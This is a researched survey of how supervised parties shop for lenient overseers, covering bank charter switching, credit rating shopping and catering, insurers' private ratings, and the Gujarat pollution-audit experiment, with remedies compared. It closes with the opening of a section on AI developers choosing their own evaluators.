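The Obama administration first proposed merging the OTS and the OCC into a single bank supervisor. The Cato Institute opposed the merger and suggested that the FDIC instead charge higher insurance premiums to banks under charters with larger past losses. Cato's proposal was meant to solve a problem seen at Washington Mutual, whose premiums depended largely on its OTS rating and so stayed in the lowest band through 2007, even as the FDIC's private view of the bank worsened.

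Congress abolished the OTS and kept the OCC. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the OCC to absorb the OTS's operations by 21 July 2011, and the Senate investigators urged the OCC to dismantle the OTS completely, according to HousingWire. The Federal Reserve took over the companies that owned thrifts, and the FDIC took over state-chartered thrifts. A federal thrift could no longer change its federal regulator by becoming a national bank, but it could still leave the OCC by switching to a state charter.

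## Do bond issuers shop for credit ratings, and does this inflate them?

Bond issuers shop for ratings, and the ratings they publish are often too high as a result. Before 2008, agencies probably also relaxed their own standards to win business. But it is hard to say how much either practice contributed to the failure of ratings in the financial crisis, because the agencies' models of mortgage defaults were also badly wrong.

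Researchers can test these claims more directly for bonds than for banks. CAMELS ratings are confidential, whereas most credit ratings are public, and two or three agencies often rate the same bond. The three largest agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

### Choosing the agency with the highest opinion

Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, tested whether companies shop for ratings on ordinary corporate bonds. He estimated which agencies tended to rate each company's bonds higher than other agencies, then checked which agencies rated its new bonds. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favored the company, and the pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating. Companies also often delayed a less favorable rating until after selling the bond.

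Bonds with ratings biased upwards were later more likely to be downgraded or to default, so the favorable agencies were on average too optimistic, rather than just better informed about the company. Kronlund also found the most shopping among complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts. All of this could happen without any agency changing its standards, though some of the favorable ratings may have been catering.

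*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) followed 30,499 tranches of structured products, most of them backed by mortgages, from their first rating to January 2008. Tranches are slices of the claims on a pool of loans. The owners of the lower tranches take losses first, so a seller can make bonds with the top grade, AAA, out of risky loans.

In the raw figures, agencies had downgraded 13 percent of tranches with one rating, 16 percent of those with two and 22 percent of those with three. A likely reason is that sellers needed more ratings for products that were harder to evaluate. Among tranches of the same type and year, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, and those rated only by S&P did worst. This is consistent with ratings shopping, but the estimate reverses the raw pattern, so it depends heavily on whether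 type and year capture the differences in complexity.

An episode from 2005 is more convincing. S&P's model for one kind of structured product assumed that defaults by companies in different industries were unrelated. As a result, sellers could often reach their target ratings with less protection against losses than other agencies would have required. In December 2005, S&P revised its criteria and put tranches from 18 deals under review. Fourteen of the 18 deals had ratings from S&P alone. The sellers seem to have found the most lenient model and avoided the others.

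Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping explained the collapse of ratings, because more than 80 percent of the tranches in their sample had ratings from two or three agencies, and a seller who publishes several ratings has less opportunity to hide a bad one. But they noted that a seller who can threaten to drop one agency may get lenient ratings from both, which would be catering.

### Matching a competitor's rating

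In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested the two explanations against each other on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of which were pools of other structured products. Their main sample covers 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion in AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P had both rated 85 percent of these tranches by value. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it a AAA, both did so 96 percent of the time.

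CDOs with two AAA ratings did worse than those with one. If sellers had shopped among honest agencies, the CDOs with two should have been safer, since they had passed two tests. Compared with CDOs rated by both agencies, those rated only by S&P had about half the odds of an S&P downgrade, and those rated by just one of the two had roughly a third of the odds of a formal default event. However, only 11 percent of the deals had a rating from just one of the two, and these may have differed in ways that the study missed.

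The second test avoids that problem by using 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated. Griffin and colleagues compared the two agencies' assumptions for each deal. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by an average of 30 percent, and their estimates of default correlation, the tendency of loans to default together, differed by 57 percent. If both sets of assumptions were put into the same model, the size of the AAA tranche would differ by about 10 percent, yet the two agencies nearly always approved a AAA tranche of the same size.

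Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10 percent larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved about 7 percent more than its own model allowed. So if S&P's model allowed $350 million and Moody's allowed $385 million, S&P would add roughly $25 million to its model's figure. Moody's made similar adjustments, about half as large, when S&P's view of the underlying loans was more favorable.

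CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered larger downgrades. This is evidence against the innocent explanation for the adjustments, which is that a competitor's higher figure might reflect something real that the agency's own model left out. Adjustments made for that reason should have made ratings more accurate, or at least no worse. S&P also later downgraded a CDO by more if it had originally judged the underlying loans to be riskier than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have gone back to their own earlier opinions once the business was no longer at stake.

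This is the best evidence of catering in any market considered so far, because it compares an agency's rating with that agency's own model rather than with another overseer's opinion. It also fits what two former Moody's managers told the official inquiry into the crisis. Eric Kolchinsky said he had been able to refuse only one questionable deal, and that the banker then got the two AAA ratings he wanted by bringing in another agency. Gary Witt said banks used the threat of dropping an agency as leverage.

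The results for single ratings appear to contradict those of Benmelech and Dlugosz, but the two studies looked at different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the securities inside CDOs, and their data stop in January 2008, before the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010. Shopping may have mattered more for the simpler securities, and catering more for the CDOs that banks built from them.

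### Better ratings for better clients

If agencies inflate ratings to earn fees, the clients who pay them most should benefit most. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The study controlled for lasting differences between issuers, so the result can't be explained simply by big issuers selling better bonds. The advantage was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom, as Bolton and colleagues' model of fee-driven rating inflation would predict.

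*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared large and small issuers of mortgage-backed securities. According to Griffin and colleagues, large issuers got more favorable ratings, and their securities then did worse. This is hard to explain without some leniency, since securities that earned higher ratings through better loans should not have done worse. The comparison doesn't show whether the agencies wanted the fees or whether large issuers were better at designing securities to suit the rating models.

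*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) provides a more recent test, using companies that borrow from banks. A downgrade raises some of these companies' borrowing costs much more than others'. When that increase would be one standard deviation larger, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 26 percent. Companies that expect to keep their rating might be more willing to accept a loan that becomes more expensive after a downgrade, which would produce the same pattern even if rating agencies weren't favoring them. The study reduces this problem by comparing the same loans over time, as the cost of a downgrade changes.

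### A new competitor, and a new source of fees

The best-known study of competition between agencies, Becker and Milbourn (2011), used the growth of Fitch, long a distant third to Moody's and S&P. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others. As it grew, Moody's and S&P gave companies higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. Griffin and colleagues point out that Becker and Milbourn found inflation but no support for shopping, so Moody's and S&P seem to have lowered their standards.

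Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disputed this. The industries where Fitch gained the most business may have differed from others in ways that also affect ratings. For example, if Fitch grew fastest among electricity companies, and those companies had unusually steady incomes, ratings would be higher where Fitch was strong even if no agency had reacted to its growth. When Bae, Kang and Wang accounted for such differences between industries, the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared.

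This objection is serious because the original study measures competition only by Fitch's share. The evidence from CDOs avoids this weakness, since both agencies rated the same deals, but it comes from a market where the clients were a few powerful banks. Competition may well have lowered standards there and had little effect in the corporate bond market, where an agency has thousands of clients and losing one matters less.

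There is clearer evidence that agencies give higher ratings when issuers pay for them. Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, but S&P went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began to charge them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed. They rose only for bonds expected to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from leniency.

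A general change in the economy can't easily explain this result, because it would have affected both agencies. But the result shows only that S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, which may not be inflation, since S&P might have been too strict before. The result is also old and comes from a simple market.

### Were the models just wrong?

The main rival explanation of the 2008 failures is that the agencies honestly believed models that were mistaken. The worst mistake concerned default correlation.

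Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and a tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche has less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money. Now suppose that house prices fall nationally one time in ten, and that 46 percent of borrowers default when prices fall and 6 percent default otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10 percent chance of default overall, but the tranche now loses money about one time in ten.

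An error like this grows when a CDO buys tranches from many such pools, because a national fall in house prices damages all of them at once. On average, 70 percent of the assets in the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined were securities backed by mortgages or home equity loans, and about three quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. The CDOs were therefore much less diversified than you would expect from the number of loans behind them.

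Corporate bond ratings support the view that the models were to blame. The same agencies rated corporate bonds and were also paid by the issuers, but the average corporate downgrade in the recession of 2001 and 2002 was only 1.8 notches. Structured products downgraded in 2008 fell by 5.6 notches on average. If payment by issuers were enough to ruin ratings, corporate ratings should have failed as badly.

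The theories of shopping and catering, however, also predict that the damage will be worst in complex products. A wrong model is also not necessarily an honest mistake. In 2004 Moody's changed the model it used for many CDOs, and a former insider's rough calculation suggested that the new assumptions were more relaxed. An earlier paper by two of the three researchers behind the CDO study found that the S&P group that rated new business used more favorable assumptions than the group that monitored old ratings.

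Agencies loosening their ratings to match a competitor probably explains only part of the collapse. If every CDO's AAA tranche had been limited to the smaller of the two sizes implied by the agencies' assumptions, the tranches would have shrunk by about a tenth, which was not enough to prevent downgrades of five or six notches. Both agencies were too optimistic about housing, and catering to issuers made their ratings somewhat worse.

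### Did buyers notice?

Inflated ratings do less harm if buyers recognize them and pay less, as many do in the corporate bond market. Kronlund found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds with ratings biased upwards. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, compared ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by investors. Where the issuer-paid rating was more favorable, the company had to pay a higher yield. Some companies with flattering ratings borrowed from better-informed lenders instead, to avoid that higher yield.

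He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found something similar for mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA. Losses were higher on securities with a single rating, and the initial yields on those securities predicted their losses. Investors apparently suspected that the seller had hidden a worse rating.

Buyers of CDOs were less successful. Griffin and colleagues found that these buyers accepted yields 0.04 percentage points lower on deals that both main agencies had rated, although those deals later did worse. On a typical deal, the second rating was worth about $1.5 million to the seller, roughly three times the agency's fee. Yields did not reflect the agencies' upward adjustments either. Buyers guarded against shopping, but the problem was probably catering, which leaves no missing rating to make them suspicious.

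A buyer can also recognize an inflated rating and still want it. Some banks and insurers, including US life insurers today, can hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so they benefit from a rating that is too good, particularly if the bond also pays a high yield.

### Private ratings for insurers

US states regulate insurers and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since 2004, the NAIC has let insurers use agencies' credit ratings instead of its own assessment for most bonds. The rating determines how much capital an insurer must hold in case the bond defaults.

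The NAIC made these requirements more precise in 2021. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers previously had to hold capital worth 0.39 percent of any bond rated between AAA and A−. The requirement is now 0.16 percent for a AAA bond and 1.02 percent for an A− bond. For $100 million of A− bonds, it rose from $390,000 to just over $1 million, so a slightly better rating became worth much more.

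Many insurers now use private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to whoever pays for them. These ratings get the same capital treatment as public ones. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated securities have grown about tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, or 8 percent of the assets in their main accounts (Drexler and Polacek 2026, *Market Knows Best*). In one recent quarter, 9.7 percent of the bonds they bought had such ratings (S&P Global 2026).

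Drexler and Polacek found that the insurers whose required capital rose most under the new rules also increased their use of private ratings the most. Gschossmann and colleagues found the same using a somewhat different method. Insurers say they use private ratings for confidentiality, but that alone would not explain why the change in capital rules affected who used them. Gschossmann and colleagues also found that the increase included bonds sold publicly but rated privately, so insurers seem to have wanted the private rating itself, and not just investments that happen to come with one.

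Several groups have tried to measure how inflated these ratings are.

| Source | Comparison | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The NAIC's withdrawn report, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* | Private ratings and the NAIC's own grades for 109 securities | 2.7 notches |
| Gschossmann and colleagues | Privately and publicly rated bonds from the same company in the same quarter | Capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower |
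| Li, Oh and Ricciardi's *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), according to Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) | Write-downs on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade | 2.5 to 3.3 notches |
| Drexler and Polacek | Defaults on privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade | 1 notch, or 3 for investment-grade bonds |

The NAIC's figure is the most quoted but the least reliable. The regulator withdrew the report in May 2025 after rating agencies fought over it. KBRA, which issues many private ratings, says the report's 109 securities came from a total of 8,152. All 109 had moved to a private rating. An insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when the regulator's grade is unusually low, so the average gap is probably larger for securities that moved than for the rest. The figure is therefore useful evidence of shopping, but a poor estimate of how inflated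 private ratings are in general.

Comparing bonds from the same company is a much better test, because it removes most differences between borrowers. Privately rated bonds are more often secured on particular assets, which could justify a better rating, but Gschossmann and colleagues allowed for differences in the bonds' terms. They also found that privately rated bonds yielded 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Buyers would have had less reason to demand so much extra yield if the private ratings were deserved.

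Part of that extra yield compensates investors because privately rated bonds are harder to sell, not because they are more likely to default. Drexler and Polacek separated the two effects by looking at actual defaults from 2020 to 2025. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. For investment-grade bonds, the gap was 1.3 points. The private ratings were therefore inflated, but by less than yields alone would suggest.

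Li, Oh and Ricciardi found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to be written down as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded them less often. They estimated that insurers would need up to $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings were accurate, according to Institutional Investor. Cox and colleagues at KBRA replied that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated holdings. They put the missing capital at $4 billion, only about 0.5 percent of what the industry already held.

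KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about size is fair. On these estimates, inflated private ratings don't threaten the industry, though they could matter for an insurer that holds a lot of investments with such ratings. Drexler and Polacek's September 2026 study weakens the other two objections, because it used defaults and found more inflation among investment-grade bonds.

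The evidence that small agencies are more lenient than large ones is thinner. In the NAIC's withdrawn report, small agencies' private ratings were 3.0 notches above the regulator's own grades, compared with 1.9 notches for large agencies. More than 80 percent of insurers' private ratings come from small and medium-sized agencies, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Li and co-authors' main data do not identify which agency rated each bond, as Cox and colleagues point out, so the Li study can't show whether small agencies are more lenient.

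The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which advises central banks, pointed to the same gap in October 2025. It warned that smaller agencies "may face commercial incentives" to give better grades, which raised the risk of "inflated assessments of creditworthiness", according to Carrier Management (2025). The BIS was describing a motive for catering, but nobody has yet compared these agencies' private ratings with their own models, as Griffin and colleagues did for CDOs. The inflation could also come from insurers choosing whichever agency honestly gives the highest rating.

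Private ratings also complicate the earlier finding about who pays, because investors paid for the inflated ratings in Drexler and Polacek's data. Investors want accuracy when an error would cost them money, but a rating that is too high also lets an insurer hold less capital. For example, earlier research found that the agency Egan-Jones produced better ratings than its larger competitors when investors paid for them. Egan-Jones now does a lot of private rating work, and more recent research that Gschossmann and colleagues cite found its ratings biased towards optimism.

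Insurance regulators have acknowledged that their own position is weak. The NAIC accepts ratings from any federally registered agency that applies, so regulators "are relying on them with no oversight", according to *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026). The NAIC is preparing a process for vetting agencies, and in September 2026 it was also planning new checks on ratings as part of tighter rules for insurers' private credit (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*).

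It has also adopted a power to challenge individual ratings. This was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reported in June that it had been delayed. Regulators will be able to reject a rating only if it differs from their own assessment by at least three notches, about the average gap in the NAIC's withdrawn report. If another agency has rated the bond, the insurer may be able to use that rating instead.

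## What has been shown to reduce shopping and leniency?

The best evidence on how to reduce leniency comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, a second team checked the auditors' work, and false reports fell by about 80 percent. Governments have mostly tried weaker remedies in banking and credit ratings, and there is little evidence that those worked.

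### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid a certified private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could close the factory or have its electricity cut off.

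The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at a factory, and let the Board strike them off for false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), while factories paid an average of 24,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit, according to the researchers' longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

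Working with the Board, the researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the tests and usually leave a small profit.
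- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced checks at some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent did. They reported 73 percent of factories as just below the limit, when only 19 percent were.

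Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, but auditors still reported 39 percent of factories as just below the particulate limit, when the true share was 14 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones. This is also good evidence of catering, because the same firms were more lenient with the factories that had hired them.

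Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The Board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

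A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for much of the drop, so its size is less certain than the change in reporting. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had long records of violations. They also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they called these numbers far from definitive.

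A separate part of the experiment tested whether more government inspections would help. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and the Board cited more factories for violations, but it did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. In Duflo and colleagues' preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about half as much as under the audit reform, and the drop could have been due to chance. The extra inspections may therefore have reduced pollution modestly or not at all.

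### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every factory under the new system got all four. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test the parts separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors had been paid more but not checked, they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the factory. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have won business even with the colleges' checks. Random assignment without a regulated price might have left auditors with too little money to do the tests.

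There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under that system, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although the researchers did not randomize its timing. There is also tentative evidence that auditors at old-system factories became more accurate soon after the colleges checked one of their clients, so checks may help even where clients choose their auditors.

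The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people checking them. But according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the Board approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015.

### A fixed price does not stop shopping

New York garages that tested vehicle emissions had a reason to be lenient even though the state fixed the price of a test, because customers still chose the inspector. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 private facilities from 2007 to 2010. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. But a driver who failed was 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars.

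Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars. In the raw figures, each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this amounts to about 1 percent fewer failures. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers controlled for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood.

Busy areas might have better-maintained cars or more skillful mechanics, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself. Three comparisons make it more convincing:

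- Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbors. They had no customers to lose.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but not in newer ones. The rules let older cars pass with two of the car's self-checks incomplete, and newer ones with only one, so mechanics could more easily pass a bad older car by clearing its fault codes.
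- More competition did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Each extra rival nearby increased leniency about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But new garages with few or no rivals were stricter, so these estimates suggest that they were more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five rivals nearby.

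Bennett and colleagues did not observe any cheating directly, and nobody assigned rivals to garages at random, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three comparisons. The results suggest that the fixed fee in Gujarat would have achieved much less if factories could still have chosen their auditors. Occasional government checks were not enough either. New York's motor vehicle department made nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, including at least one at every facility. These audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences.

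### Stopping troubled banks from leaving

US regulators have tried to take away the choice of overseer only from the banks with the most reason to misuse it. In July 2009, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council said that banks should change charter or federal supervisor only for legitimate business reasons. It told agencies not to consider a bank's request to switch while serious enforcement action against it was pending.

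Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 turned part of this policy into law. A bank generally cannot convert between a state and a national charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or an informal agreement with its supervisor, over a significant problem. The ban does not apply if the new supervisor sends the old one a plan for fixing the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days. A bank applying to convert must also send its current supervisor a copy of the application, and that supervisor must tell the new one about any ongoing investigation.

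The notice requirement addresses the problem at Vineyard Bank, where the OCC said it had not known about some of the previous regulators' actions. The ban would not necessarily have stopped Colonial Bank, which left the OCC while the agency was still preparing a downgrade. The ban could even encourage a bank that expects trouble to leave sooner. Section 612 also applies only to charter conversions, so it does not stop a state bank from switching its federal regulator from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve.

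These rules probably prevent the most blatant escapes, but there is no good estimate of how many. A fall in conversions by troubled banks would not be enough to produce one, because conversions that look like escapes were already rare. The rules also don't stop an agency from being lenient with a healthy bank to discourage it from leaving.

### Changing how bond sellers pay for ratings

In 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their initial reviews of mortgage-backed securities, whether or not they were hired to rate them. These reviews had been free.

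In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying an agency before it issues a rating removes its incentive to inflate the rating, because it gets the same money for a bad rating as for a good one. But the seller can still buy several ratings and publish the best, so the plan also needs compulsory disclosure. An agency paid in advance may also put in less effort. The model mostly leaves out the possibility that a seller who dislikes a rating will take its next deal elsewhere.

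*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) says the agreement failed because sellers had no reason to pay for a review by an agency they knew to be strict. Lucas, a former Moody's analyst, is giving an insider's judgment rather than a measurement. The agreement also had little chance to be tested, because sales of new subprime mortgage bonds, the riskiest kind, had fallen from $509 billion in 2006 to two small issues in all of 2008.

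Congress had already tried adding competitors with a 2006 law that made it easier for new agencies to get federal recognition. Lucas cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 30,000 ratings in which newer agencies tended to grade the same bonds higher than Moody's, S&P and Fitch did. This fits the theory that a newcomer without a reputation has little to offer a seller except a better grade, though the comparison does not show which ratings were right.

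### Disclosing hidden ratings

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, compulsory disclosure removes the bias that shopping causes. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, proposed in 2009 that companies disclose preliminary ratings, but never adopted the rule. European Union law requires rating agencies to disclose which structured products they have reviewed, even if the seller then hires another agency. Buyers can then see that a rating is missing, but not what it would have been.

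Even complete disclosure would cover only the opinions that sellers ask for. A seller who can tell from an agency's published methods that it would be strict can avoid asking. Sellers may have done this in the deals that only S&P rated before it changed its model in 2005. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure would not eliminate this implicit shopping.

Another possible check on leniency is to let agencies that were not hired publish their own ratings. Since 2010, an SEC rule has given them access to the data behind structured products. Lucas reports that the rule has probably produced no unsolicited ratings, because nobody pays for the work.

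### Assigning raters, and making sellers rotate them

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken that would have stopped sellers of structured products from choosing which agency rated a product first. A board overseen by the SEC would have assigned that agency, though sellers could still have bought additional ratings.

The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study and gave the SEC wide discretion over what to do next. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public roundtable rather than a rule. The SEC held one in 2013 but did not create an assignment system. Opponents had argued that a board might choose badly, that investors might treat its choice as a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have little reason to improve.

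Lucas also makes the last objection, expecting that an agency with a fixed fee and a guaranteed share of the work would cut costs rather than improve its analysis. The Gujarat reform dealt with this by checking auditors and paying the accurate ones more, but that would be much harder for credit ratings. An engineering college can remeasure a factory's smoke within days, whereas a AAA rating may take years to prove wrong, and even then one default could be bad luck. A board could judge agencies on their record over hundreds of bonds, but it would have to wait for the results. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for assigning overseers whose measurements someone can cheaply repeat, but weaker evidence for assigning other kinds.

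The European Union chose rotation instead. Since 2013, it has limited how long a seller can use the same rating agency for resecuritisations (structured products built from other structured products), generally to four years. The rule covers a small part of the market that had already shrunk drastically after the financial crisis, so it has had little opportunity to change ratings.

Rotation also leaves the choice of the next overseer to the client. Gujarat's old system barred clients from using the same auditor for more than three years, but false reports were still common because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could find another client. In US bank examinations, by contrast, a schedule determines which regulator examines a bank next.

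### Would the overseers be any good without the conflict?

Lucas mainly argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not make agencies good at their job. His evidence comes from the period after July 2007, when sales of new subprime bonds collapsed and S&P had almost no new fees to win by keeping old ratings high. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected 292 of 400 subprime bonds to lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those as investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July 2008, UBS expected 257 bonds to lose all their principal, as they later did, and S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade.

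Lucas concludes that decades of selling ratings to bond issuers had left S&P's analysts without the skill to judge credit. He had worked at UBS until 2008, so he was comparing S&P with his own former colleagues, but market prices at the time reflected an equally bleak outlook. The evidence is convincing that S&P was not slow to downgrade because it hoped for new subprime fees. It is less informative about why S&P had initially rated the bonds so highly, when plenty of fees were available. Agencies may also be slow to downgrade because downgrading means admitting a mistake.

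The Gujarat auditors became more accurate as soon as the new system began, which shows that overseers sometimes have the skill and just need a reason to use it. Lucas may be right that rating agencies would take longer to improve, but that is a reason to combine new incentives with checks on quality rather than keep the old incentives.

His own proposal is to cap what an agency earns from issuers at what it earns from selling research to investors. Agencies earned about 20 times as much from issuers as from this research, so the change would be drastic, and nobody has tried it. It would also work badly if investors wanted inflated ratings, as life insurers sometimes do.

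One possible response to that problem is to reduce the rewards for a high rating. The Dodd-Frank Act required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, and insurance regulators stopped using them to set capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities. The growth in insurers' private ratings after the opposite change in 2021 is indirect evidence that reducing the rewards could help.

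### One overseer, or several that clients cannot choose?

Having a single overseer would end shopping. In New York, a garage's first nearby rival had the largest effect on its pass rate, so removing one rival from a crowded area would probably achieve much less than going from two garages to one. In Bolton and colleagues' model, one honest rating agency is also better than two when enough investors are trusting.

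But a monopoly has drawbacks besides the quiet life that Rosen described. If its methods are wrong, the errors affect everyone it judges, and outsiders have no other verdicts to compare with its own. Regulators would also lose the comparisons that revealed the difference between state and federal examiners.

Random assignment avoids some of these drawbacks because it removes the client's choice without removing the other overseers. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked at the factories, so regulators could still compare them and drop the worst. But a client with an unreasonable auditor would need some way to appeal, since it could no longer switch to another.

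Frequent reassignment can waste what an auditor has learned about a client. Someone measuring smoke needs to know little about a factory's past, but a bank examiner or financial auditor may need a year or more to understand a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The client still couldn't dismiss a strict auditor, but the two would have more time to become friendly, so the repeat checks would matter more.

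### The remedies compared

The strength of evidence in this table refers to whether the remedy reduces shopping or leniency.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | What happened | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and pay for accuracy | Choice and fee dependence; the checks also narrow differences in leniency | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and pollution fell | Strong for the whole package, weak for each part |
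| Fixed price with free choice of inspector | None fully; inspectors still depend on repeat business | Garages with more rivals passed more cars | Moderate evidence that it is not enough |
| Limits on conversions by troubled banks | Choice, but only for banks already in trouble | Probably stopped some escapes | Weak |
| Fees for ratings whether or not the seller uses them | Part of fee dependence | Sellers avoided strict agencies, according to Lucas | Weak; theory suggests it needs disclosure too |
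| Disclosure of preliminary ratings | Secrecy | Never required in full | Theory only |
| Data for agencies that were not hired | Secrecy | Probably no unsolicited ratings | Moderate evidence that it failed |
| Assignment of rating agencies | Choice | The SEC never set it up | None for ratings; indirect support from Gujarat |
| Rotation with the client choosing the successor | Part of choice | Did not prevent false audits in Gujarat; barely tried for ratings | Weak, and mostly unfavorable |
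| A single overseer | Choice and differences in leniency | Ends shopping, but leaves no rival to expose mistakes | Mostly theory |

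## How much choice do AI developers have over who evaluates them?

AI developers have more say over their evaluators than banks have over their supervisors. A developer can usually decide which outside body tests its unreleased models, what that body sees and how much of the evidence it may publish. Often it can also decide against any outside testing. But METR, one of the best-known evaluators, refuses payment, so developers can't influence it with fees.

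### Who tests the models, and who pays

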